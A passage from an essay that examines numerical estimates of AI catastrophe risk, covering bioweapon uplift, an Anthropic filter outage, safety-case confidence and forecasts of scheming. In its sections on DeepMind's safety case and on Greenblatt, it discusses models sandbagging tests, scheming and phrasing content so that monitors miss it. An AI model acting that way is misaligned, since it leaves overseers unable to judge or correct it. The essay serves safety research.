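| Average | | 0.065% | 0.48% | 0.09% |

The unprotected assistant adds 0.415 percentage points to the chance that an attempt succeeds, or about one extra successful attack every 24 years. The protected assistant adds 0.025 points, or one every 400 years. If a successful attack kills 1,000 people, the protected assistant adds 2.5 expected deaths per year.

This result is sensitive to its inputs because it is a small difference between two uncertain numbers. If people who spend a year without AI succeed 0.5% of the time instead of 1%, the risk added by the protected assistant doubles. If attackers are twice as fast as the red team at evading safeguards, a year-long attempt gets six months' worth of help and a three-month attempt gets six weeks' worth. Suppose that much help from an unprotected assistant would give success chances of 2.5% and 0.3%. The protected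 assistant would then add about four times as much risk as before.

The developer can guard against the second error by hiring testers who are more skilled than the expected attackers and paying them well for success. Testing the safeguards cannot correct the first error, because the chance of success without AI is estimated by experts. According to *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), red teams can measure how hard it is to reach a dangerous capability, but connecting this to overall risk needs more research.

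Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind their calculation. They admit that some are false, but believe developers can make all of them cautious. One is that the number of attempts per year is fixed, although a more capable assistant might encourage more people to try. Another is that attackers make the same requests as they would to an unprotected assistant, but a clever attacker might reorganise the work to need fewer answers.

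Safeguards can also fail after release. Clymer and colleagues therefore have the red team continue its work and require the developer to correct a dangerous deployment within a month. They simulated a new trick that defeats every safeguard at once. With their example settings, the risk took three months to exceed the limit, because attackers still needed time to finish their projects. The developer would not have this time if an attack took only days or needed only a few answers, and they leave such cases to future work. They describe the calculation as a "toy model" with highly uncertain inputs.

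### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

The figures in the columns for no assistant and an unprotected assistant could in principle come from an experiment. Hong and colleagues reported the best one so far for biology in February 2026. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either language models from mid-2025 or only the internet while working on laboratory tasks resembling those needed to build a virus. In the group with language models, 5.2% completed all the tasks, compared with 6.6% in the internet-only group.

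These percentages correspond to 4 people out of 77 and 5 out of 76. One more success in the first group would have made the rates almost equal. A rough 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from 0.22 to 2.8, so the language models might have cut the novices' chance of completing everything by more than three quarters or nearly tripled it. Researchers would need about 1,600 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an increase from 6.6% to 9.2%.

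Hong and colleagues got more information by pooling results from the individual tasks, which many more people completed. They estimated that language models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison. If the uncertainty is roughly log-normal, there is about an 85% chance that the models helped at least a little.

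Suppose a developer puts the yearly probability of a biological attack without AI at 0.1% and multiplies it by the trial's result. This gives 0.14%, with a range from 0.074% to 0.26%. If the developer's limit is an increase of 0.1 percentage points, the central estimate is within the limit but the top of the range exceeds it. The trial can't show whether the developer meets the limit, or even whether the model makes an attack more or less likely.

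The range becomes much wider if the attacker has to complete several tasks and the developer applies the multiplier to each one. For five tasks,

$$0.74^5 \approx 0.22, \qquad 1.4^5 \approx 5.4, \qquad 2.62^5 \approx 120.$$

The yearly probability would then be 0.54%, with a range from 0.022% to 12%. This calculation is flawed because it applies the same multiplier to every task, and a task that novices already complete more than half the time can't become 2.62 times as likely to succeed. A fivefold increase in the chance of completing all the tasks is also hard to reconcile with the completion rates of 5.2% and 6.6%, so the developer should not calculate the overall uplift by multiplying the task results.

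Even a precise trial wouldn't measure how many people will decide to attempt an attack because a model makes it look feasible. The volunteers may also have been less determined than a terrorist, or more capable. And models have improved since mid-2025, so a current model probably gives more help than the interval indicates.

### Forecasts of AI-enabled epidemics

When experiments leave so much uncertain, modellers again rely on experts. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 specialists in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong track records. The median specialist put the probability of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths at 0.3% per year. This estimate rose to 1.5% if an AI could match a team of leading virologists on a difficult test about laboratory problems. It fell back to 0.4% if there were also safeguards on AI models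 and compulsory screening of DNA orders.

Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030. According to the institute, OpenAI's o3 model had reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Anyone who gave 0.3% for the present and 1.5% if such a model existed should therefore have raised that estimate to 1.5% almost immediately, unless the safeguards were in place.

The error about timing doesn't prove that the fivefold increase is wrong. A virologist may know a great deal about what stops amateurs from making a virus but very little about how fast AI improves. However, the timing was the only part of the forecast that could be checked quickly. Checking the fivefold increase would take far longer, since even at 1.5% per year there is a 93% chance of no such epidemic in five years.

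The experts expected AI to do well on a written test later than it did, but the trial by Hong and colleagues suggests that they may also have overestimated how much this would raise the risk. They expected a large rise, yet language models from about the same time did not clearly help novices finish their laboratory work. These two errors partly cancel in an estimate of today's risk, but only by chance, and they may not cancel for the next model.

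### Eleven months without the filters

Sometimes the factor that fails is one the developer believed it controlled. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that judge whether a conversation is dangerous, to block help with biological weapons. On 14 August 2026, it disclosed that these classifiers had not been running on the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that the gap lasted from May 2025, when Anthropic first deployed models with these safeguards, to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and produced some 133 million exchanges.

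A software setting meant for internal use had turned off both blocking and logging, so nobody received a warning. Outside companies had recruited the contractors, and many had not been screened in a way that would have stopped even the less capable attackers Anthropic worries about. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have been hired.

Afterwards, Anthropic had its Claude Sonnet 5 model search everything people had written on the platforms in that period. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. Employees read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse, only a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real risk, but it now thinks other unknown problems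 of this kind are more likely. It revised its assessment of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from "very low" to "low". (It also raised its current rating for misalignment to "low", but attributed that to incidents in cybersecurity tests.)

The absence of known misuse is reassuring about those eleven months, as long as the search would have recognised it. It says less about the risk Anthropic was taking. In the invented example with ten attempts a year, suppose one attacker in ten had found work as a contractor and the others faced the normal safeguards. The average risk added by the assistant would be

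$$0.9\times0.025+0.1\times0.415=0.064$$

percentage points per attempt, about 2.6 times what the developer had calculated. In most years, no attack would succeed either way.

The safety case by Clymer and colleagues claims that the safeguards will stay in place, citing the developer's own commitments and the observation that outsiders are unlikely to be able to remove them. Anthropic's safeguards had a gap that no outsider caused. In the paper's simulation, the developer notices the failure and responds within one month, which leaves two months to spare. Anthropic took eleven months to discover its gap, partly because the setting that caused it had also switched off the records.

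Modellers can reply that this is a reason to write the factors down. Murray and colleagues suggest adding a factor for the probability that an attacker gets unrestricted access to a model. A developer that had assumed 5% for contractors could change it to 100% and see how much the total changes, without altering the estimates for laboratory skill or the number of attackers. A rating of "very low" contains no such number to correct. Murray and colleagues similarly argue for publishing uncertain estimates because critics can then identify the exact number they dispute.

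Murray and colleagues add that recorded outcomes can show a numerical prediction to be wrong. If a model predicts ten times as much damage from cyberattacks and recorded losses hardly change, something in the model is wrong. Smaller errors are harder to detect. The average payment to gangs using the LockBit ransomware fell from about $30,000 in 2024 to about $5,000 in 2025, after the police had disrupted the group. A doubling of the damage because of AI could easily go unnoticed among changes of that size. Researchers also can't tell from total losses which factor was wrong, because an estimate with twice as many attackers and half the chance of success predicts the same total.

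Explicit factors help least when the modeller has left out a whole route to harm. Anthropic's February report had not considered the contractor platforms as a source of risk. A risk model written by the same people at the same time would probably have omitted them too, even if all its numbers were correct.

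## When the argument may be wrong: a particle collider and two AI inability arguments

When the Large Hadron Collider, which smashes protons together in a tunnel near Geneva, started up in September 2008, critics feared that a collision could create a black hole that would swallow the Earth, or a lump of "strange" matter that would turn everything it touched into more strange matter. Physicists at CERN, the laboratory that runs the collider, replied that cosmic rays have struck the Earth at higher energies for billions of years without destroying it. This reply had a gap, because anything a cosmic ray created would move so fast that it might pass straight through the Earth, while the collider could create something slow enough to stay. The physicists therefore extended the argument to very dense stars, which would stop even fast particles and have also survived.

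Arguments like this can produce extremely small probabilities. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the CERN physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke at Oxford of probabilities below $10^{-40}$. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg objected in *Probing the Improbable* (2010) that such a number is only as reliable as the argument behind it. The underlying theory may be false, or the physicists may have modelled the problem badly or miscalculated.

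Analysts usually report a narrower uncertainty than this. A reactor analyst who gives a range for a pump's failure rate allows for a wrong number in the model, and one who compares two models allows for a wrong model. Neither allows for a flaw in the theory that both models share or a mistake in the arithmetic.

### The formula for argument error

Let $X$ be the disaster and $A$ the statement that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the probability of the disaster is the probability of "disaster and sound argument" plus the probability of "disaster and unsound argument". Writing each of these as a product gives

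$$P(X) = P(X \mid A)\,P(A) + P(X \mid \neg A)\,P(\neg A),$$

where $\neg A$ means that the argument is unsound. A safety report normally states only $P(X \mid A)$, the probability of disaster if its argument is right.

Suppose the report puts the risk at 1 in a billion. Suppose also that 1 in 1,000 arguments of this quality is wrong, and that if this one is wrong, the risk of disaster is 1 in 1,000. Then

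$$P(X) = 10^{-9}\times 0.999 + 0.001 \times 0.001 \approx 10^{-6},$$

or about 1 in a million, a thousand times the stated risk. Nearly all of it comes from the second term. If the physicists refined their calculation until the stated risk was $10^{-40}$, the total would fall by only 0.1%. To reduce it substantially, they would have to make the argument less likely to be wrong, or show that the Earth would probably survive even if it were.

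### How often careful arguments are wrong

To estimate $P(\neg A)$, Ord and colleagues looked at how often experts make mistakes elsewhere. Reason's *A 1-in-1,000 Chance of Gotterdammerung* reports that Ord cited a survey that found leading scientific journals retracted between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 of their articles, and gave miscalculated doses of medicine as an example of arithmetic errors. The paper also cites a finding that 1 in 10 articles in Nature and the British Medical Journal contained flawed statistical results. Ord and colleagues thought it would be very bold to put the probability of error in the collider argument much below 1 in 1,000, but they granted 1 in 10,000 for the sake of argument.

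None of these base rates fits the collider well. Most mistakes never lead to a retraction, and many statistical flaws don't invalidate an article's conclusion. The rates range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10, and the collider argument received more scrutiny than an ordinary article.

At least one earlier risk study in the same field contained an error. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) describes how a team of physicists under Wit Busza assessed the danger from an earlier American collider. Under one set of assumptions, the team found that the probability of catastrophe was below 1 in 5,000, and called this "a comfortable margin of error". After the physicist Adrian Kent pointed out problems in the analysis, the team lowered the bound to 1 in 50,000 and stopped trying to say what risk would be acceptable. Correcting an error can therefore make a collider look safer, as it did here. But physicists have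 written only a handful of such studies, so if just 1 in 1,000 contained a serious error, it would be surprising to have found one already, unless this mistake counts as minor.

### The risk if the argument fails

Ord and colleagues call $P(X \mid \neg A)$ the most difficult part of the formula to estimate. They consider a value below 0.15% "overly bold" without a substantive argument. If the argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, a value of 0.15% gives a risk of $1.5 \times 10^{-7}$, or about 1 in 7 million. With 6.7 billion people alive in 2008, the expected number of deaths was about 1,000.

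The obvious objection is that 0.15% has no basis in data. We have no record of colliders whose safety arguments were wrong, so we can't count how often such colliders destroy a planet. If we can choose the number freely, the formula can make anything look dangerous. For example, an argument that a new bread recipe does not threaten the Earth might also contain a mistake, and using 0.15% would make the recipe look about as risky as the collider.

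This doesn't happen with bread because we have many other reasons to think baking is harmless, which remain when one argument fails. There were other reasons in the collider's case too. Even if the cosmic ray argument was wrong, a black hole would still have had to form, survive (physicists expect tiny ones to evaporate almost at once) and grow quickly. A critic could use these conditions to defend a figure far below 0.15%, but that defence is also an argument that might be wrong.

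Suppose two arguments for safety, both based on physical theories, each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of error, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if both fail. If their errors are independent, both fail one time in a million, and the risk from argument error is 1 in a billion. But the arguments, like the reactor pumps, can fail from a common cause. If one error in ten comes from an assumption they share, both fail about one time in 10,000, and the risk from argument error is 1 in 10 million.

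Sandberg, posting on his blog as Anders3 (2008), admitted that this is awkward. People can safely ignore most unlikely possibilities when the stakes are low. But for global catastrophes, he wrote, even "ridiculously low" probabilities matter, and the set of barely possible risks is so large and fuzzy that we have no rational way to tell which ones to ignore.

The formula is therefore much better at discrediting a tiny probability than at replacing it. It does provide a ceiling without any guess about $P(X \mid \neg A)$, which can't be more than 1:

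$$P(X) \le P(X \mid A) + P(\neg A).$$

If an argument has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the risk is at most about 0.1%. That bound is too high to be useful when the outcome is the end of the world, but it shows why it would help to know how likely a safety argument is to be wrong. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative risk limit of $10^{-7}$ per year. If the risk is 1 in 1,000 when the argument is wrong, the developer needs to be at least 99.99% sure of the argument to stay within that limit.

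### Seven claims at 99.3% each

In *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how confident a reader should be in an AI safety argument. They used Assurance 2.0, a method by the safety researchers Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. It requires the developer to check an argument's logic, then look for objections (called defeaters), and only then attach probabilities.

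Barrett and colleagues use as their example a template for arguing that a model cannot do serious harm through cyberattacks. Nobody can test a model for novel attacks, because nobody has thought of them yet, so for these the template relies on a fast response. Barrett and colleagues expanded its claim that the developer will detect any new type of attack and take the model offline within seven days. The probabilities below are invented for illustration. The second column gives confidence in each claim given its evidence, and the third gives confidence in a side-claim that the evidence applies, for example that a shutdown drill resembled a real emergency.

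| Claim | Given the evidence | Side-claim | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring detects every new type of attack within 1 day | 60% | 80% | 48% |
| The developer revises the safety case within 5 more days | 90% | 90% | 81% |
| The developer takes the model offline within 1 more day | 80% | 70% | 56% |
| The three steps follow each other without delay | | 80% | 80% |

If the seven probabilities are independent, the confidence in the seven-day claim is their product, about 17%. Assurance 2.0 also has a more cautious method that adds up the doubts. Here the doubts are 40%, 20%, 10%, 10%, 20%, 30% and 20%. They total 150%, which is more than 100%, so the guaranteed minimum confidence is zero. Barrett and colleagues list independence as an assumption of both methods, but the second doesn't need it, because the probability that at least one claim is false cannot exceed the sum of the doubts,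 however the claims are related.

For 95% confidence in this fragment, each of the seven probabilities would have to be about 99.3% under either method. An argument with 70 such parts would need about 99.93% for each. To reach the 99.99% in the earlier example, even this small fragment would need the doubt about each claim to be below about 1 in 70,000. One of the claims is that executives will shut down a profitable product within a day, and it is hard to imagine evidence that would make anyone that sure of it.

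However, 17% is the probability that every part of the argument holds, which corresponds to $P(A)$ in the collider formula, not the probability that the model is safe. The model could be safe even if part of the argument fails. For example, the developer might detect an attack in two days, revise the safety case in three and still meet the deadline, or no new type of attack might appear. Barrett and colleagues treat the parts as necessary as well as sufficient, so their method doesn't count these possibilities. A low result means that the argument provides little reason for confidence, and the reader has to rely on whatever else is known about the risk.

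### A panel of fifty language models

Barrett and colleagues had no access to human experts, so they estimated the probability of each claim by adapting the Delphi method, in which a panel of experts give estimates, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise. Their panel was 50 copies of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, with 40 roles among them, such as macroeconomist or technology futurist. The copies answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. Barrett and colleagues gave more weight in the final figure to copies that had changed their answers less between rounds.

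They first tested the panel on 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all posted after the model's training data ended and since resolved to yes or no. The panel's probabilities were better calibrated than those of the human forecasters, meaning that they matched the actual frequencies more closely, even though the humans had later information, sometimes by more than six months. But the panel tended to avoid extreme probabilities, and a forecaster can be well calibrated without being informative. For example, if 40% of the answers are yes, someone who says "40%" every time is perfectly calibrated.

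Barrett and colleagues then asked the panel how likely each of eight objections to the cyber argument was to hold:

| Objection | Panel's probability |
|---|---|
| Attackers' own data undermine the evaluation | 73% |
| Cyber risks outpace monitoring | 71% |
| Serious attacks stay undisclosed | 69% |
| Combined scores miss real capabilities | 68% |
| Developers have incentives not to shut a model down | 67% |
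| Evaluators bias the tasks under pressure | 66% |
| Developers can't see how others enhance the model | 62% |
| The model schemes to get around fine-tuning | 19% |

If the objections were independent, the chance that none of them holds would be about 1 in 3,700. This figure applies to an unfinished template, and Barrett and colleagues expect developers to deal with most of the objections by improving the system or the argument.

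They ran the procedure ten times, and the standard deviations between runs were only 4 to 7 percentage points. They consider this reproducibility a major advantage over human experts. But fifty copies of one model share its mistakes, as the students' programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment sometimes did, so their answers can be reproducible and still wrong. Seven of the eight answers lie within 11 points of each other, which suggests that the panel could barely distinguish between the objections. The test on Metaculus doesn't settle whether the panel's estimates are reliable here, because those questions had definite answers, while it is unclear what event would show that "cyber risks outpace monitoring" was true.

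### Graydon and Holloway's objection

Engineers were attaching probabilities to safety arguments long before AI developers became interested in doing so. According to Barrett and colleagues, Graydon and Holloway reviewed the proposed methods in 2017 and found that some could give implausible results. The methods' proponents had mostly illustrated them with examples and seldom tested them in controlled experiments or against historical cases. Graydon and Holloway concluded that the methods "require further validation" before being used to approve critical systems.

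The product method can give implausible results. Suppose a developer is 90% confident in a broad claim. A more careful colleague splits it into ten narrow claims, examines each one and is 98% confident in each. The product is $0.98^{10}$, or 82%, so the better argument gets the lower score.

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these criticisms should not apply to Assurance 2.0, because their method assigns probabilities only after reviewers have judged the argument valid and sound, and it errs on the side of caution. Neither defence is very convincing. Reviewers may wrongly judge an argument to be sound, which is the error Ord and colleagues worry about. And the Apollo estimate of "less than 5 percent" shows that multiplying cautious numbers can produce a result that is too low. To correct this, Assurance 2.0 lets assessors raise the confidence by hand when an argument proceeds in small, well-justified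 steps, but the size of the correction is a matter of opinion.

Most practitioners share these doubts. Barrett and colleagues cite interviews with 19 people who work on safety cases, of whom 13 had a negative view of quantitative methods, five had no clear opinion, and one had a positive view.

Bloomfield and Rushby themselves say that the absolute numbers carry little significance and recommend using them for comparisons. Barrett and colleagues agree, and show how this might work. The fragment faces two objections. New types of attack have gone undetected for weeks, and managers under commercial pressure may ignore the shutdown procedure. In the example, answering the first raises the confidence in the seven-day claim from 17% to 25%, and answering the second raises it only to 20%. So the developer should start with the monitoring, even if nobody believes the 17%. (As with the ranking of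 weaknesses in a reactor, this works only if the probabilities are at least roughly in proportion.)

They think working out the numbers can still improve a safety case, because it makes developers consider systematically the many things on which confidence depends. They recommend that developers recruit outsiders to attack the argument, since the people who wrote it want it to succeed. In one case they cite, an outside review of a missile defence system found a risk of launching a missile by accident.

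### The case for Gemini 2.5 Pro

In 2025, Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro was almost certainly incapable of causing severe harm by scheming when used inside the company. DeepMind argued that a scheming model would need to be as stealthy as the most skilled people to get past oversight. It would also need at least basic situational awareness, which means knowing facts about itself and its surroundings and being able to exploit them. As evidence that Gemini lacked these abilities, DeepMind cited the model's poor results on five tests of stealth and eleven of situational awareness.

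*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett et al., 2026) describes how six reviewers examined this argument for about a day a week over three months. They asked how much more likely the test results would be if each claim were true than if it were false, and graded the answer in words. They rated the support as "moderate" for the claim that the model doesn't reliably show the two abilities on DeepMind's tests, but only "weak" for the claims the safety case needs, which are that the model lacks the abilities that would matter in actual use.

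Part of the reason is that the tests overlap. In nine of the eleven tests of situational awareness, the model has to realise that it can't complete a task without changing a configuration file. A model might fail all nine because it gives up too early or handles the tools badly, even if it understands its situation. Suppose that a model without situational awareness fails such a test 99% of the time, and a model with it fails 60% of the time. One failure is then $0.99/0.60 = 1.65$ times as likely if the model lacks the ability. Someone who starts at 50% and treats eleven failures as independent ends up 99.6% sure that it does:

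$$\frac{1.65^{11}}{1.65^{11}+1} \approx 0.996.$$

The reviewers count only about three distinct kinds of test. With three independent failures, the same person ends up 82% sure.

These numbers are invented, because the reviewers decided not to give any. They thought that the probabilities would be highly subjective, that the evidence overlapped too much, and that the real dispute was whether the tests measured the right abilities. The two reviewers who weighed the evidence found that doing so made them examine it from different angles, but said the results were "not directly useful".

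Only two of the five stealth tests gave meaningful support to DeepMind's claim. One requires the model to sabotage something and remove the traces, and the other requires it to phrase forbidden content so that a monitor misses it. A third test requires long-term planning, so a model capable of stealth could still fail it. The reviewers counted the remaining two as weak evidence against the claim. In one of these, current models swayed people's decisions without their noticing between 35% and 56% of the time.

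A model might also fail tests on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. DeepMind listed this as a limitation but didn't rule it out. DeepMind's argument needs the model to lack only one of the two abilities. That should protect the argument if one set of tests is misleading, but sandbagging could make both misleading at once. If each set has a 10% chance of being misleading, independently of the other, there is a 1% chance that both are. If half of that 10% comes from sandbagging on both sets, the chance rises to about 5%.

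### Whether severe harm requires stealth

The tests matter only if a model needs both abilities to cause severe harm. For stealth, DeepMind reasoned that ordinary oversight has stopped all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging their companies. The reviewers found no case studies or data to support this and looked for counterexamples. Stealth played no part in two major software failures. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012, a software error at the trading firm Knight Capital sent out more than four million orders in 45 minutes and cost the firm over $460 million.

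These examples are weaker than they look because both were accidents, while DeepMind's claim is about employees who mean to do harm. Knight Capital's loss was also less than half of the $1 billion that the reviewers adopted as the threshold for severe harm. A better example, which the reviewers mention only in passing, is the French bank Société Générale, where a trader hid unauthorised bets that cost the bank €4.9 billion in 2008, even though he would not have ranked among the world's most skilled saboteurs.

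DeepMind deserves credit for publishing the argument in enough detail to criticise. It had already listed many of the weaknesses itself, including the small number of people in its human comparisons. The reviewers judged the safety case by the standard for a decision to deploy a model, but they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it to make such a decision or meant it as exploratory research. They also regard the safety case's gaps as typical of the field.

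If the inability argument is wrong, the risk that remains is easier to study than the collider's. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the argument is wrong, a 1% chance that a capable model would then attempt severe harm, and a 10% chance that monitors would fail to stop it. The risk from argument error is

$$0.2 \times 0.01 \times 0.1 = 0.0002,$$

or 1 in 5,000. The first two figures would be largely guesswork, but the developer could test the monitors. The trouble is that the 10% has to hold in the case where the argument is wrong. If it is wrong because the tests underestimated the model's stealth, the monitors are facing a stealthier model than the developer expected. If they would miss half of its attempts, the risk rises to 1 in 1,000.

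Barrett has since moved further away from numbers. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worry that people under time pressure will approve safety cases, some partly written by AI, that nobody properly understands. They propose that whoever approves a system must show they can explain the argument, reason with it, make predictions from it, challenge it and revise it. They work through an example of an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write its code, but haven't yet tried the tests on real decision-makers.

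### Safe by design or safe on test

Feakins and colleagues object that AI safety cases mostly argue that a finished model is safe to release because the developer tested it and found no serious problem. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and tests such as simulated bird collisions are only one part of the argument for its safety. An AI developer would likewise have to show how it chose the training data and methods to reduce each hazard, and how it will manage the hazard until it retires the model.

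This criticism bears on argument error. An argument that rests on one kind of evidence fails if that evidence is misleading. DeepMind's argument would fail in this way if the model had been sandbagging, but sandbagging wouldn't affect evidence about how the developer filtered the training data. The reviewers of DeepMind's case made a similar point when they criticised it for relying almost entirely on tests of behaviour.

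Feakins and colleagues also observe that most AI safety cases are qualitative, and they accept this. They expect many quantitative methods from older industries to work poorly for systems as unpredictable as language models. But they want developers to record the risk that remains after each safeguard and to name someone responsible for accepting it. In their example, a training method from OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI evaluation organisation, reduced scheming from over 10% to under 1%, and someone would then have to decide whether to accept the remaining risk.

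Existential catastrophe is a problem for this approach because engineers combine the probability of a harm with its severity. Feakins and colleagues note that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing human extinction, the severity would appear infinite. Multiplying probability by severity then gives an infinite risk whether the probability is 1 in 100 or 1 in $10^{40}$, so a reckless developer and a careful one get the same result.

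They suggest that the ALARP principle eases the problem, because a developer may stop adding safeguards once the cost is grossly disproportionate to the improvement. But this works only if the severity is finite. If extinction is infinitely bad, no cost is disproportionate to any reduction in its probability, and the developer could never stop. With a finite figure, such as eight billion deaths, lowering the probability by one in a million saves 8,000 lives on average, which the developer can compare with the cost of a safeguard. The comparison still requires an estimate of how much the safeguard lowers the probability, and the argument for that estimate may also be wrong.

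## Personal and panel probabilities of AI catastrophe

No AI system has yet caused a catastrophe by scheming, so nobody can estimate the probability of one from past failures, the way Ullian did for rockets. People who give a probability start from a prior, based mostly on arguments about training, and update it on evidence. One such argument is that good behaviour in training does little to distinguish a model that shares its developer's aims from one that only pretends to, because both will behave well. How much weight such arguments deserve is a matter of judgement.

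The updating, by contrast, follows a fixed rule. Write the probability $p$ as odds, $p/(1-p)$. Then

$$\text{new odds of scheming} = \text{old odds} \times \frac{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{scheming})}{P(\text{evidence} \mid \text{no scheming})}.$$

The fraction on the right is a likelihood ratio. Suppose an honest model passes some test 99% of the time, and a scheming model, which usually recognises the test, passes it 95% of the time. The honest model is then only 1.04 times as likely to pass as the scheming one, so someone who thought there was a 25% chance that a model was scheming should lower that to 24% after it passes.

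The safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in *How will we update about scheming?* (2025), puts the probability that the first AIs able to replace top human experts are scheming at about 25%. Another researcher, in *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, estimates about 15% for the first AIs that could speed up alignment research tenfold, down from the 25% they might have guessed in 2022. That drop corresponds to a likelihood ratio of 1.9 to 1, a small update for a period in which language models changed enormously. Getting from 25% to below 0.25% would take eight independent updates of that size.

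### Greenblatt's threshold of 0.25%

Greenblatt set 0.25% as the standard for what he calls a high-assurance safety case. A developer would have to show that the total existential risk it causes over the company's lifetime is below that figure, including indirect risks such as a model sabotaging important work or someone stealing it. Ideally, he would like the entire industry's combined risk to stay within about 0.25%, forever. He chose the figure by weighing the risk against the harms of delay, including the deaths that occur in the meantime (about 0.7% of the population each year), and he has some sympathy for a limit of 1%.

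In early 2025 he gave AI companies less than a 20% chance of producing such safety cases if, within four years, they build AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive work. One obstacle is preventing theft, which would require security that withstands the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. He thinks no company is likely to achieve that in time.

The other main obstacle is scheming. Greenblatt can imagine that the model's architecture, its behaviour and experiments on deliberately misaligned models all turn out favourably, and that this brings his probability of scheming down to about 3%. To get from there to his threshold, the developer needs roughly another 13 to 1 in favour of safety:

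$$\frac{0.03}{0.97}\times\frac{1}{13}\approx 0.0024,$$

or 0.24%. The result depends heavily on the starting point.

| Probability before the last step | After a further 13 to 1 | Ratio needed to reach 0.25% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3% | 0.023% | 1.2 to 1 |
| 3% | 0.24% | 12 to 1 |
| 9% | 0.76% | 39 to 1 |
| 25% | 2.5% | 133 to 1 |

A reviewer whose initial risk estimate is 0.3% needs almost no further evidence. One who starts at 9% and looks at the same evidence as Greenblatt ends up with an estimate three times the permitted risk, though both reviewers have updated correctly.

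The developer could get the last factor from a control argument instead of from evidence about the model's aims. The factor then applies to catastrophe instead of scheming, but the arithmetic is almost the same. Greenblatt thinks there is perhaps a 40% chance that control can't reduce the risk tenfold without making the company uncompetitive. He gives about a 15% chance that the other evidence is good enough to justify 3%. If these are independent, the chance of getting both the tenfold reduction and the 3% is 9% (60% × 15%). Even with both, the remaining risk would be 0.3%, which is still slightly too high.

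Greenblatt estimates, optimistically, that earlier AI systems could help with the missing research by adding the equivalent of six years of safety work. But five of those years would come from systems that speed up research tenfold, and a developer would first have to show that those systems weren't sabotaging the research.

Greenblatt expects companies to go ahead without a high-assurance case, and thinks that the more responsible ones probably should, because stopping would leave the lead to less careful competitors. He would therefore rather researchers estimate the risk and look for clear evidence of danger than design tests that are useful only if they show safety. One can reject that strategic advice and still accept the arithmetic, but the arithmetic depends on somebody's prior. Greenblatt recognises this and specifies that he means the risk as judged by well-regarded safety researchers,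 whose estimates he expects to be roughly like his own.

### Panels that disagree by a factor of 100

Other people's estimates differ considerably from his. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity. Some were specialists in the threats, and others were "superforecasters", generalists with excellent records on short-term questions. The median AI expert put the probability that AI causes human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. The middle half of the AI experts' estimates ranged from 0.25% to 12%.

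*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the participants argued for four months, with incentives to share their best arguments, and that neither side materially changed the other's view. The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people chosen because they disagreed. It reports that the concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics at 0.12%. Moving from the first figure to the second would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 200 to 1. The sceptics' figure covers all the world's AI for the rest of the century and is already below Greenblatt's threshold for a single company, so by their estimate a developer could meet his standard without presenting any evidence.

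The institute's newest results come from a standing panel that it surveyed in May and June 2026. It asked about an AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the people alive within five years, and had the panel assume either slow or rapid progress in AI up to 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives these medians for the experts:

| AI progress to 2030 | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
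|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

These estimates are not comparable with the 3% from 2022, because a catastrophe can kill a tenth of humanity without causing extinction. The difference between the rows is more informative. Optimists and pessimists agreed that rapid progress is more dangerous because it leaves society less time to adapt. They disagreed about whether smaller disasters would prompt governments to act before one this large occurred. The median expert gave a 62% chance, and the median superforecaster 70%, that by 2050 AI will cause a disaster with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage.

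Some of the spread probably reflects who takes part. In the 2022 tournament, 42% of the domain experts had attended meetups of the effective altruism movement, in which AI risk is a central concern, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. The format of the question can matter even more. When the institute asked members of the public for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5%. When it asked a similar sample to fill in "1 in X", after showing them examples such as the chance of dying from lightning, the median was 1 in 15 million, which is lower by a factor of 750,000. The experts have more practice with small probabilities than the public does, but the format probably affects their answers too.

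### Calibration

Forecasters' past accuracy might help decide whose estimates of AI catastrophe to trust. A few hundred forecasts between 10% and 90% are enough to reveal poor calibration, because about three in ten of the events given a 30% probability should occur.

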